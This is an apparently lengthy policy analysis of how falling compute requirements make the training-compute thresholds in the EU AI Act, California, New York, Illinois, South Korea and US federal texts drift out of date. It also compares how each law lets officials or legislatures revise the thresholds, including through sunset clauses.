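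Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. Many models have no tests in common, and a test soon becomes too easy to separate the best ones, so the researchers placed all the models and tests on one scale:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 percent, so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets 50 percent. They then related capability to training compute F:

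C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, by a factor of

g = e^(Δb / k)

To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a g of about 6.

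The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone give a g of 4, the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. When k is small, extra compute explains little of the rise in capability, and the formula attributes the rest to better methods. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the Llama 3.1 models seemed to gain so little from compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measured capability by how long a task takes a person. They compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and estimated g at about 3.5.

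*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate. Its author, Aaron Scher, measured how fast compute requirements fall for other developers once one model has reached a level of capability. For each level on an index of ten tests, Scher found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far, and fitted a line to show how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

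Rates for the separate levels ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year. Without the level that produced the 30,000× rate, the weighted average would be about 25×, so the median is the safer figure. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that the results depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used compute inefficiently. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16× and the average fell to 44×. The critic withdrew that objection but still expected some overestimation, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on the tests. Scher forecast a rate of about 20× for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between 2× and 200×.

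This catch-up rate is probably the right one for a threshold meant to cover any model with a dangerous ability, since an ability copied from a larger model is just as dangerous. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate, so it is better suited to forecasting the frontier than to predicting when small developers will reach a given ability.

The estimates also support one another less than their number suggests. Anson Ho led the 2024 and 2025 papers and wrote the Epoch AI article whose best guess is a factor of 10 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three published figures seem to agree on a factor of 3 to 4 a year, but two measure training compute and the third measures the cost of running a finished model.

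Epoch AI's article also includes a simple comparison that needs less statistical modeling. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from five years earlier, but does substantially better on the MMLU exam questions. The article puts the gain at 2 to 5 times a year. This is only one pair of models and one test, but it makes a g close to 1 hard to believe.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

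In all these estimates, an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every size of training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates how this could be wrong with a hypothetical method that halves the compute needed at 10^15 operations but cuts it a thousandfold at 10^25. A value of g measured on small models would then be much too low for the models that the laws cover.

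Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs and Transformers at small scale and found that the gap between them widened with compute. They think most past efficiency progress depended on scale in this way. The 2024 paper had estimated a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023's models, or a factor of about 2.1 a year. At 10^16 operations they found perhaps 20-fold, or a factor of only about 1.3 a year.

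By their result, the measured rate also depends on the starting point. Suppose developers keep building larger versions of the same modern network and invent nothing new. The network's advantage over an LSTM of equal compute grows by about 63 percent a year, because that advantage increases with scale. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, so the measured rate is zero.

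The sensible baseline for a legal threshold is the methods in use when the legislature chose the figure. Transformers were standard by 2023, so the gain from replacing LSTMs was complete before either 10^25 or 10^26 became law. The estimate of 2.1 a year therefore mostly reflects a change that cannot happen again, and it is little help in estimating drift since then.

In its article, Epoch AI accepts that scale matters but gives two reasons for caution. First, the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and an earlier version of the analysis extrapolated the results to 10^23. Second, capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Gains that appear only at larger scale cannot easily explain this improvement, but better data could.

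Patel and Han (2026) tested the role of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained combinations of a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. On ten fairly easy tests, the newest text improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, and the newest recipe as much as using 3.7 times. Together they were equivalent to using about 15 times the compute, or a factor of 1.57 a year.

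Patel and Han suspect that cleaner text helps small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to absorb bad text along with good. If so, gains from data would shrink with scale while gains from network design would grow. Their study also leaves out reinforcement learning, synthetic data (text written by other models) and distillation, so 1.57 is better read as a low estimate than as one that conflicts with the others.

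| Source | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small experiments, pre-training only | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extended to 2023's models | 2.1-fold |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks, two model families | 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 tests, leading models without distillation | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
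| Epoch AI | Overall judgment, all training stages | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level of capability | 16- to 60-fold |

After three years, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 10^25 if g is 2.1, about 5 × 10^23 if g is 6, and about 2 × 10^22 if g is 16. In the simple model of drift and lag, a threshold replaced three years after the evidence behind it drifts by no more than half an order of magnitude only if g is at most 1.47, which is below every estimate in the table. If the legislature tolerates drift of a whole order of magnitude, the limit is 2.15, which only the two lowest estimates meet.

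A regulator might quickly notice if AI capabilities began to grow faster. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the growth of capabilities, their method usually detected it within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration, so an official could not safely change a threshold based on this signal alone.

### How capability separates from the count

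Using a single value of g treats drift as a steady fall in the compute requirement, which is now too simple, according to the joint article by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, so officials could use the total to estimate how much a model had learned from text. Developers have since added steps that improve a model while adding little or nothing to the total.

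Reasoning training is the clearest case. A developer gives a finished base model problems with checkable answers and rewards successful attempts, so the model learns to work through problems at length. OpenAI's o1 probably began as GPT-4o, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 at its highest setting scored 77 percent. On the hardest level of the MATH mathematics test, the scores were 50 and 95 percent.

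o1's extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. If GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, as Epoch AI estimates, o1's total was at most about 4.2 × 10^25. Both totals lie between the European and American thresholds. If OpenAI had instead used a tenth more compute for pre-training, the removable error would have fallen by about half a percent, assuming a scaling exponent of 0.05.

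Part of o1's improvement comes from longer reasoning when it answers, which training compute figures don't include. The training also teaches the model to use that extra time well, so the comparison can't show how much either change contributes alone. Tools further widen the gap between training compute and what a model can do. Software such as Anthropic's Claude Code lets a model run programs and consult files, so the same trained model can do more than it could in a plain conversation.

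When a small student model is distilled from a large teacher, its abilities depend on the compute used to train the teacher, run it to produce outputs and train the student. Most rules count only the student's own training, so they miss most of the compute behind the student's abilities. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly by distilling them from Behemoth, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^25 operations.

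A model's compute total also depends on whether a rule counts the generation of synthetic data. The EU AI Act counts it, but Executive Order 14110 did not. Generating synthetic text with GPT-4o for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training budget, so the model could have had a different total under each rule. The existing rules leave out the compute used to train reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

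Some of this drift may correct itself. At the time of the article, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, a reasoning stage that uses a tenth as much compute as pre-training would soon use as much. Further gains would then require a noticeably larger total, making the compute count more informative again. However, the count would still exclude the compute used for teacher models, reward models and longer answers.

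The Epoch AI article still defends using compute to choose which models to examine. It predicts that the most advanced capabilities will keep appearing in the models with the most training compute, and recommends research into better measures alongside tests of the models themselves.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They began with the world's total compute for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assigned 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent after that. They divided this share among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run accounted for about 90 percent of that share.

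| End of year | Models above 10^25 (90 percent range) | Models above 10^26 (90 percent range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The same method gave their steady figure of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run.

When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 through 2023, the true counts all fell within its ranges. But they had used data from the same years to build the method, which weakens the test. The forecast also covers only models that meet Epoch AI's criteria for notability, such as heavy use or many citations, so it probably misses some models.

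Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly projected, a month later, about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Both forecasts use the same database, so they don't independently confirm each other. By 2030, Epoch AI's count ranges from 61 if investment levels off to 528 if it booms.

Existing models are hard to count. In *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026), the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions reported that Epoch AI's count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP had risen from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks. The consultancy could not explain the jump. The same article puts growth in frontier training compute at 44-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI puts it at about fivefold.

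Epoch AI's list has 33 models above 10^25, and its newest entries date from mid-2025. Those models come from 12 developers, so the lower figure in the news report may be a count of companies. Another 22 models might be above the threshold, so the true number in mid-2025 was probably between 33 and 55. The list ends too early to check the forecast of 77 by the end of 2026.

Only 9 of the 33 models have compute estimates that Epoch AI rates as high precision. For many of the others, its researchers used test scores to estimate how much compute a model of that quality would normally need. When they checked this method on models with known totals, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such estimates are good enough for a rough count, but they can't be used to test how closely compute tracks capability, because the researchers assumed that relationship when making them.

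Near a threshold, an error of that size determines whether the rule applies to a model. Epoch AI's guess for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, is 1.5 × 10^26 operations, with a likely range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so outsiders can't tell whether it was above the American threshold. The developer knows its own total, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that none of the regimes it examined, including the EU's, had an independent technical way to check what developers report.

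Model counts also depend on what qualifies as one model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 once, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law that treated every substantially modified version as a new model would produce a longer list from the same training runs.

### Leading models below the threshold

The models on the lists used a great deal of compute, but they are no longer always the most capable. GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, scores 1.60 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues. OpenAI's much smaller o4-mini, from 2025, scores 2.47 at its high setting, close to the 2.65 of GPT-5, the best model in their data. By their conversion, the gap between GPT-4 and o4-mini corresponds to completing tasks that take people about 25 times as long. Epoch AI thinks o4-mini probably used less than 10^25 operations. If so, and if counting the compute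 of a teacher model would not bring it over the European threshold, the threshold covers GPT-4 but not the more capable o4-mini.

According to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model. According to the analysis's title, GPT-6 probably won't repeat this. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-5's training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP, since public guesses for GPT-4.5 range from about 6 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

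In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first and Claude Fable 5.1 second on Epoch AI's capability index. The largest training run in Epoch AI's key figures for 2026 was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, though Grok 4 had been released in July 2025. Either the newer models used less compute than Grok 4, or the public doesn't know how much they used.

The estimates of g are compatible with the first possibility. If g is 6, 10^26 operations in 2026 achieve what took 6 × 10^26 a year earlier, more than Grok 4 used. A company could therefore overtake Grok 4 in 2026 with a model trained on less compute than the American threshold.

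It is harder to say whether any company has done so, because Epoch AI's list of large models stops in mid-2025 and many developers don't publish enough for outsiders to work out a compute total. Even a published total would be hard to interpret unless the developer explained whether it included the compute used for synthetic data and teacher models.

A leading model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, will stay inside it however outdated it becomes. Kumar and Manning forecast that about two dozen models will be above the threshold by the end of 2026. The threshold can therefore cover more models every year and still miss some of the leading ones.

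Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover any leading model between that figure and the current one. It would also cover GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, both from 2023. Raising the threshold would ease the burden on developers of older models but could leave out more of the leading ones.

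## What the laws allow officials to change

If the compute needed for a given ability falls severalfold a year, a compute threshold that only a legislature can change will often be out of date. A legislature can avoid this by letting officials change the threshold, as the European Union and South Korea have done. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have given officials this power, but the governor vetoed it. Under the law the state enacted in 2025, officials can only give advice on the threshold.

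### The European Commission's powers

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary". A delegated act lets the Commission amend a less essential part of an EU law without proposing a new one. The word "shall" makes this a duty, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary, so nobody can easily show that it has neglected the duty.

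Revisions are meant to make the thresholds "reflect the state of the art". This fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. It also suggests that the figure should rise as the largest training runs grow.

On this reading, it is odd that the Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason for revision, because the standard is relative and an improvement that all developers share doesn't change how much compute they need to keep up with the best models. Suppose the best model took 10^26 operations to train, and every developer then learns a method that gets ten times as much out of each operation. The next model trained with 10^26 operations will be much better, but a competitor will still need about 10^26 to match it. The improvement matters only if the leaders use it to train with less compute, as OpenAI appears to have done with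 GPT-5, or if the Commission wants to cover a fixed level of danger, which the definition doesn't mention.

The Commission can also "supplement benchmarks and indicators", so it could use a test score alongside the compute figure. It is less clear whether it could drop compute altogether, because Article 51(3) refers to thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, but only paragraph 2 contains a number.

The Commission can also act on a single model without changing the compute threshold. It may designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities, judged by the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, but no minimum amount of compute applies. The Commission could designate a model like o4-mini even if OpenAI trained it with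 less than 10^25 operations. Because the Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach in the European market, a very widely used model might also qualify on impact even if others are more capable.

Rebuttal works in the opposite direction, since it can exempt a model above the threshold. As the Center for Data Innovation explains, a developer has to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This becomes easier as those models improve. GPT-4, which is above the threshold, was among the most advanced models in 2023 but is now far behind them. Rebuttals can therefore have some of the effect of raising the threshold without changing the figure in the law.

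The two corrections depend on different people, however. A developer above the threshold has a financial reason to seek an exemption and already has the test results to support it. The Commission or the scientific panel has to find the models below the threshold that should be covered, because their developers have little reason to draw attention to them. Over-inclusion is therefore more likely to be corrected than under-inclusion, although under-inclusion is the more serious mistake for a first filter.

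Designation also has a gap. Suppose a small model in 2028 can help with a weapon as well as the best model of 2026 could. If the leading models have become more capable by then, the small model doesn't have high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them, and the Commission would have to designate it based on its impact instead.

### Three versions in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating two compute thresholds by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The bill would initially have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A new nine-member Board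 of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect. Its members would have included experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, along with one person from the AI industry and one from the open-source community.

The bill also required the agency's updated definition to apply to models that pose a significant risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. This would tend to lower the threshold as training methods improve.

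For newly trained models, though, the agency could have raised the effective threshold but not lowered it, because it had no power over the cost condition. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, which implies that $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26. A run of 10^25 operations cost only about $7 million, so the bill would not have covered the resulting model whatever compute figure the agency chose. The cost condition would also have excluded larger runs as computing became cheaper. If cloud performance per dollar rose by Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent a year, $100 million would buy about 4.7 × 10^26 operations by 2027. The bill adjusted the dollar amount for inflation, which would have raised the effective threshold further.

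The evidence had a similar problem. The agency had to consider how much compute developers had used to train *covered* models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm. A dangerous model below the threshold was not a covered model, so it fell outside this part of the review. The agency could have learned about it only through other channels, such as scientific papers or public comments.

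SB 53, the bill that followed the veto, at first kept a power of revision but gave it to the Attorney General. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the Attorney General could update the definition of a "large developer" by January 1, 2027, and annually after that. The definition had to cover well-resourced developers at the frontier of AI development. This aim differed from SB 1047's and would usually raise the threshold.

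Under the July text, officials could adjust the threshold for the leading companies by themselves, but only the legislature could extend the definition to poorer developers or developers well behind the frontier, by passing a new law. If the Attorney General found that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report promptly to the legislature with a proposal.

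Legislators removed this power from the bill within two months. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal among several changes that narrowed the bill in response to opposition. Other changes raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Under the July text, the Attorney General would also have enforced the law in court, so the same official would have decided whom the law covered and whom to sue. That may have been one objection. The legislature could have addressed it by giving the power to another agency, but it kept the decision for itself.

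California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the clause that replaced the power, requires the Department of Technology to send the legislature a report by January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards. The Department must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. In doing so, it has to take five things into account:

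- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them, with a preference for earlier answers;
- how complicated it is to determine who is covered, with a preference for simpler tests;
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

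The third and fourth considerations favor compute over tests of capability. The fifth favors it less, since outsiders often have to guess a model's total compute. None of the five concerns how many dangerous models the definition misses. The Department can still consider this, because the definitions must also "accurately reflect technological developments" and the scientific literature. But the aim is to cover models and developers "at the frontier", so the Department has no clear reason under the clause to recommend covering a dangerous model well behind the frontier.

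Keeping the definition aimed at frontier models may sometimes require a lower figure. If a company trains one of the world's best models with 8 × 10^25 operations, the present definition doesn't cover it, and the Department could recommend a lower figure or a different measure. The legislature would then have to pass a bill to change the definition.

In his 2024 veto message, Newsom wrote that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The law he signed a year later gives officials less power to keep it up to date than either earlier version did.

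### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's figure and also left any changes to their legislatures. Governor Hochul signed the final form of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill as introduced, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), requires a new office in the Department of Financial Services to report every year from 2028 and to include "recommended updates to this article, if any".

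Unlike California's Department of Technology, the New York office can issue regulations to implement the law, but it probably can't use them to replace the 10^26 threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a regulation generally cannot override a definition in a statute, though it can clarify or interpret one. The office might, for example, clarify whether the compute used to train a teacher model counts toward the total of a model distilled from it. That could affect a developer near the threshold as much as changing the threshold would. The office can also consider additional reporting requirements, so it has more control over what covered developers must do than over which developers the law covers.

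Illinois's law takes effect on the same day as New York's. Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, requires the state's emergency management agency to report by January 1, 2029, and every year after that. The agency, too, must include recommended updates "if any", but the act's own sections don't give it power to change the figure.

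The first Illinois report is therefore due about two and a half years after the governor signed the law, and the legislature would only then begin to consider a change. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 6 each year. At that rate, it will have fallen by a factor of nearly 90 by the time the report is due. Even at the lowest of the recent estimates, a factor of 1.57 a year, it will have fallen by a factor of about 3.

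If one state revised its figure, that figure would also differ from those in other states. California's clause partly addresses this by requiring the Department to align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as the law's purposes allow. If Congress enacted 10^26 without a way to revise it, this requirement could discourage California from replacing an outdated number.

### South Korea

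South Korea sets its threshold partly in a decree and partly in a ministry notice. Its AI Basic Act and the decree that implements it took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that the draft's safety duties apply to systems that used at least 10^26 operations in training and also meet criteria published by the Minister of Science and ICT. The minister must consider the state of the technology and the degree of risk. MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reported that the government said it would finalize the decree largely as drafted.

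Because the figure is in a decree, the government can change it without asking the National Assembly to amend the Act. The minister can change the additional criteria even more easily. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that already adds risk-based criteria to the compute figure. A system has to satisfy both conditions, so the minister can use the criteria to exempt an outdated model above 10^26 but not to cover a dangerous model below it. As with SB 1047's cost condition, officials can correct over-inclusion more easily than under-inclusion.

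### Federal texts in the United States

In Executive Order 14110, President Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions under which developers had to report, and to update them regularly. The order's own compute figures, including the lower one for biological models, applied only until the Secretary defined those conditions. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the order defined the models it covered in two complementary ways, with a general description of dangerous models and with technical conditions. The Secretary could change the conditions without changing the description.

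The same institute sees an advantage in this kind of division when Congress uses it, because a statute gives the general definition democratic legitimacy and an agency can keep a more detailed one up to date. The executive order let the Secretary revise the figure, but Congress had not put the general definition in a statute. The power to revise a figure easily is of little use if the whole rule is just as easy to abolish. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it, which also ended the Secretary's power to revise the figure.

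The U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft of the Great American AI Act did the reverse. It puts 10^26 in the definition of a frontier model and includes no revision clause among its definitions. But the transparency and audit requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

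The successor bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, defines a frontier developer using technical specifications in a separate subsection. This separation would make the specifications easier to amend, but it wouldn't in itself let an official amend them. The bill's upper tiers depend on money as well as compute. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan summarizes the "large" tier as developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in qualifying spending, and the "very large" tier as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in qualifying spending. A rise in AI spending could therefore bring more companies under the heavier duties even if the compute threshold stayed the same.

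### How the designs compare

The table runs from the designs that give officials the most room to correct a threshold to those that give them the least.

| Text | Who can change the figure | Standard for changing it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Reflect the state of the art, "when necessary" | 10^25 stays; designation and rebuttal remain possible |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Secretary of Commerce | Technical conditions, updated regularly | Interim 10^26 stays |
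| SB 1047 (vetoed) | State agency, with a board's approval | Models with a significant risk of critical harm; yearly | 10^26 stays |
| South Korea's decree | National government; minister sets extra criteria | For the extra criteria, technology and risk | 10^26 stays |
| SB 53, July 2025 text | Attorney General | Well-resourced developers at the frontier; yearly | 10^26 stays |
| SB 53 as enacted | Legislature, with yearly advice | Models and developers at the frontier | 10^26 stays |
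| New York and Illinois laws | Legislature, with yearly advice | None specific to the figure | 10^26 stays |
| Great American AI Act draft | Congress | None in the definitions | Transparency and audit duties end after three years |

The European law ranks first because the Commission can raise or lower the threshold and can also act on individual models. SB 1047 would rank higher if timetable were the only criterion, because an agency that had issued no regulation by January 1 would clearly have missed its deadline, whereas the Commission can always say that a change is not yet necessary. SB 1047 also had the standard best suited to catching dangerous models as training became more efficient, but its cost condition would have kept the agency from applying that standard to cheaper models.

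If officials do not act, the old figure stays in place under every text except the federal discussion draft. SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53 provided for this expressly, so that a missed deadline would not leave the state without a definition. This is sensible for developers, who need to know which rule applies, but it also means that a company that benefits from an outdated figure can keep benefiting by delaying the new one. The federal draft would pressure Congress to act, but if Congress did not, the duties would end for every developer, including those with the most dangerous models.

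When a figure hasn't changed, officials may have checked it and found it still right, or they may never have checked it. Article 51 doesn't require the Commission to explain a decision to keep the figure, and the agencies in New York and Illinois need to recommend updates only if they have any. California's law is stricter. The Department must recommend *whether* to update each definition, so even advice to keep 10^26 has to appear in a report to the legislature.

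## Sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and self-adjusting figures

Under nearly all existing and proposed AI laws, a compute threshold stays in force unless someone revises it. Legislatures in other fields have tried to change this default by making laws expire, writing formulas that adjust a figure every year, and ordering agencies to carry out reviews by a fixed date.

### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their defaults, since a legislature can extend a temporary law and repeal a permanent one. The default matters because passing a bill is hard, and a sunset clause shifts that burden from people who want to change the law to people who want to keep it.

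Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that a legislature that has to decide twice will have better evidence the second time. This helps most when the first decision is likely to be wrong, as with newly recognized risks. After a frightening event, the public often overestimates the danger and politicians can't resist the pressure to act, but a temporary law lets them act without committing themselves permanently. Companies also tend to know more than legislators about their own products, and a company that will face the same legislators again in three years has some reason not to mislead them now. AI fits this description well, because its risks are new and often only developers know how much compute they used.

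Gersen qualifies his support for temporary laws, because legislators may study a bill less carefully if it is temporary. If they got the law right the first time, voting on it again takes effort and gives opponents a convenient chance to end it. A distant expiry date also changes little, because lobbyists will treat the law as permanent until the date is near.

Opponents have much less reason to fight a short law than a permanent one, at least if they expect it to end on time. A version of Gersen's arithmetic shows how much less. Suppose a law costs a company v a year, and the company counts each later year's cost at δ times the cost of the year before. A permanent law then costs v / (1 − δ) in total, and a law certain to end after n years costs a fraction 1 − δ^n of that. With δ = 0.9, the fraction is 27 percent for a three-year law and 65 percent for a ten-year one.

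Temporary rules can leave people unsure what the law will be, but Ranchordas (2015) argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary, because laws that keep up with society give more certainty in the long run. Another 2015 article by Ranchordás advises regulators who can't make informed predictions about a new product to adopt temporary rules and review them systematically. Regulators can also use sunrise clauses, which delay the start of a rule so that companies have time to adjust. An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology recommends both devices for AI, mainly to keep outdated rules from slowing progress.

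Legislators can learn from a trial period only if they can tell what the rule did. Ranchordás (2021) warns in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* that poor design limits the internal validity of experimental rules, so observers can be less confident that the rule caused the results. This is a serious problem for frontier AI laws because catastrophes are rare with or without a law, and three years without one would be only weak evidence that the law worked. Officials could compare models just above the threshold with models just below it, but there may be only a few of each.

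A sunset clause is also a slow way to correct a number. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls threefold a year, the law would have to expire about once a year to keep the error within a factor of about three, and the legislature would need a replacement ready almost at once. A sunset clause is better suited to deciding whether to keep the law at all.

### What happens when the date arrives

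The most direct evidence comes from a study of temporary laws in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, described in Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation*. Temporary laws grew from 3.49 percent of all legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth. Most of those in the study expired, contrary to the common belief that legislatures renew nearly everything. But Bar-Siman-Tov also reports a large gap between theory and practice, and doubts that temporary laws lead to better or more experimental regulation. Expiry doesn't necessarily mean that a law was reassessed, because some temporary laws deal with temporary problems and can end without anyone studying whether they worked.

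American states tried sunsets on a large scale from the 1970s, mostly to force reviews of their agencies. Gersen reports that the reviews imposed significant costs on agencies and legislative committees, with few or uncertain benefits, and that the idea quickly fell out of favor. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that the first round of reviews eliminated low-value agencies, and that the process became routine once the remaining agencies learned how to survive it. By the 1990s several states had repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with milder audits. The institute wants to revive sunsets in another form, so it did not write its account of their decline as an opponent.

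Kysar (2011) is more skeptical than Gersen and argues that sunsets don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, on emergency laws, treats the accompanying review as central to whether a sunset works. Both views are compatible with Gersen's theory, since he warned that a second decision helps only if legislators use the new information.

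Gersen's article gives two American examples with different outcomes. In late 2005 Congress could agree only to extend the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, an antiterrorism law, for three months, and it renewed most of them in March 2006. The 1994 ban on certain assault weapons, which had a ten-year limit, lapsed despite proposals to make it permanent. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends less on the temporary policy itself than on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return without it. This explanation would cover both cases.

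By that reasoning, an AI law's chances of renewal depend on which rules would apply if it expired. The federal discussion draft would have ended both its suspension of state AI laws and its new federal duties after three years. Developers would then have faced the state laws again, so even companies that disliked the federal duties might have wanted Congress to renew the package. If nothing would replace a law, its opponents only have to let it expire.

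Supporters also say that sunsets make laws easier to pass. Underhill and Ayres (2022) tested this on 1,639 American adults in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*. Each read one proposed law, about either drug overdoses or the health of Medicaid patients. They randomly varied whether the law had no sunset, an ordinary one or one that depended on an evaluation, and whether its content was neutral, liberal or conservative. Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. The participants were members of the public and the laws were about health, so the result may not carry over to legislators voting on AI, but it does weaken the argument that an AI law needs a sunset to pass.

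### A lapse or an outdated rule

The main danger of a sunset is that protection ends because the legislature is deadlocked. The danger of a permanent law is that an outdated threshold never goes away. To compare them, suppose that an up-to-date law is worth 1, no law is worth 0, and the law with its old threshold is worth w. Without a sunset, the legislature updates the law with probability u. With a sunset, it updates the law with probability q, lets it lapse with probability l, and otherwise renews it unchanged. The sunset is then the better choice when

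(q − u) × (1 − w) > l × w

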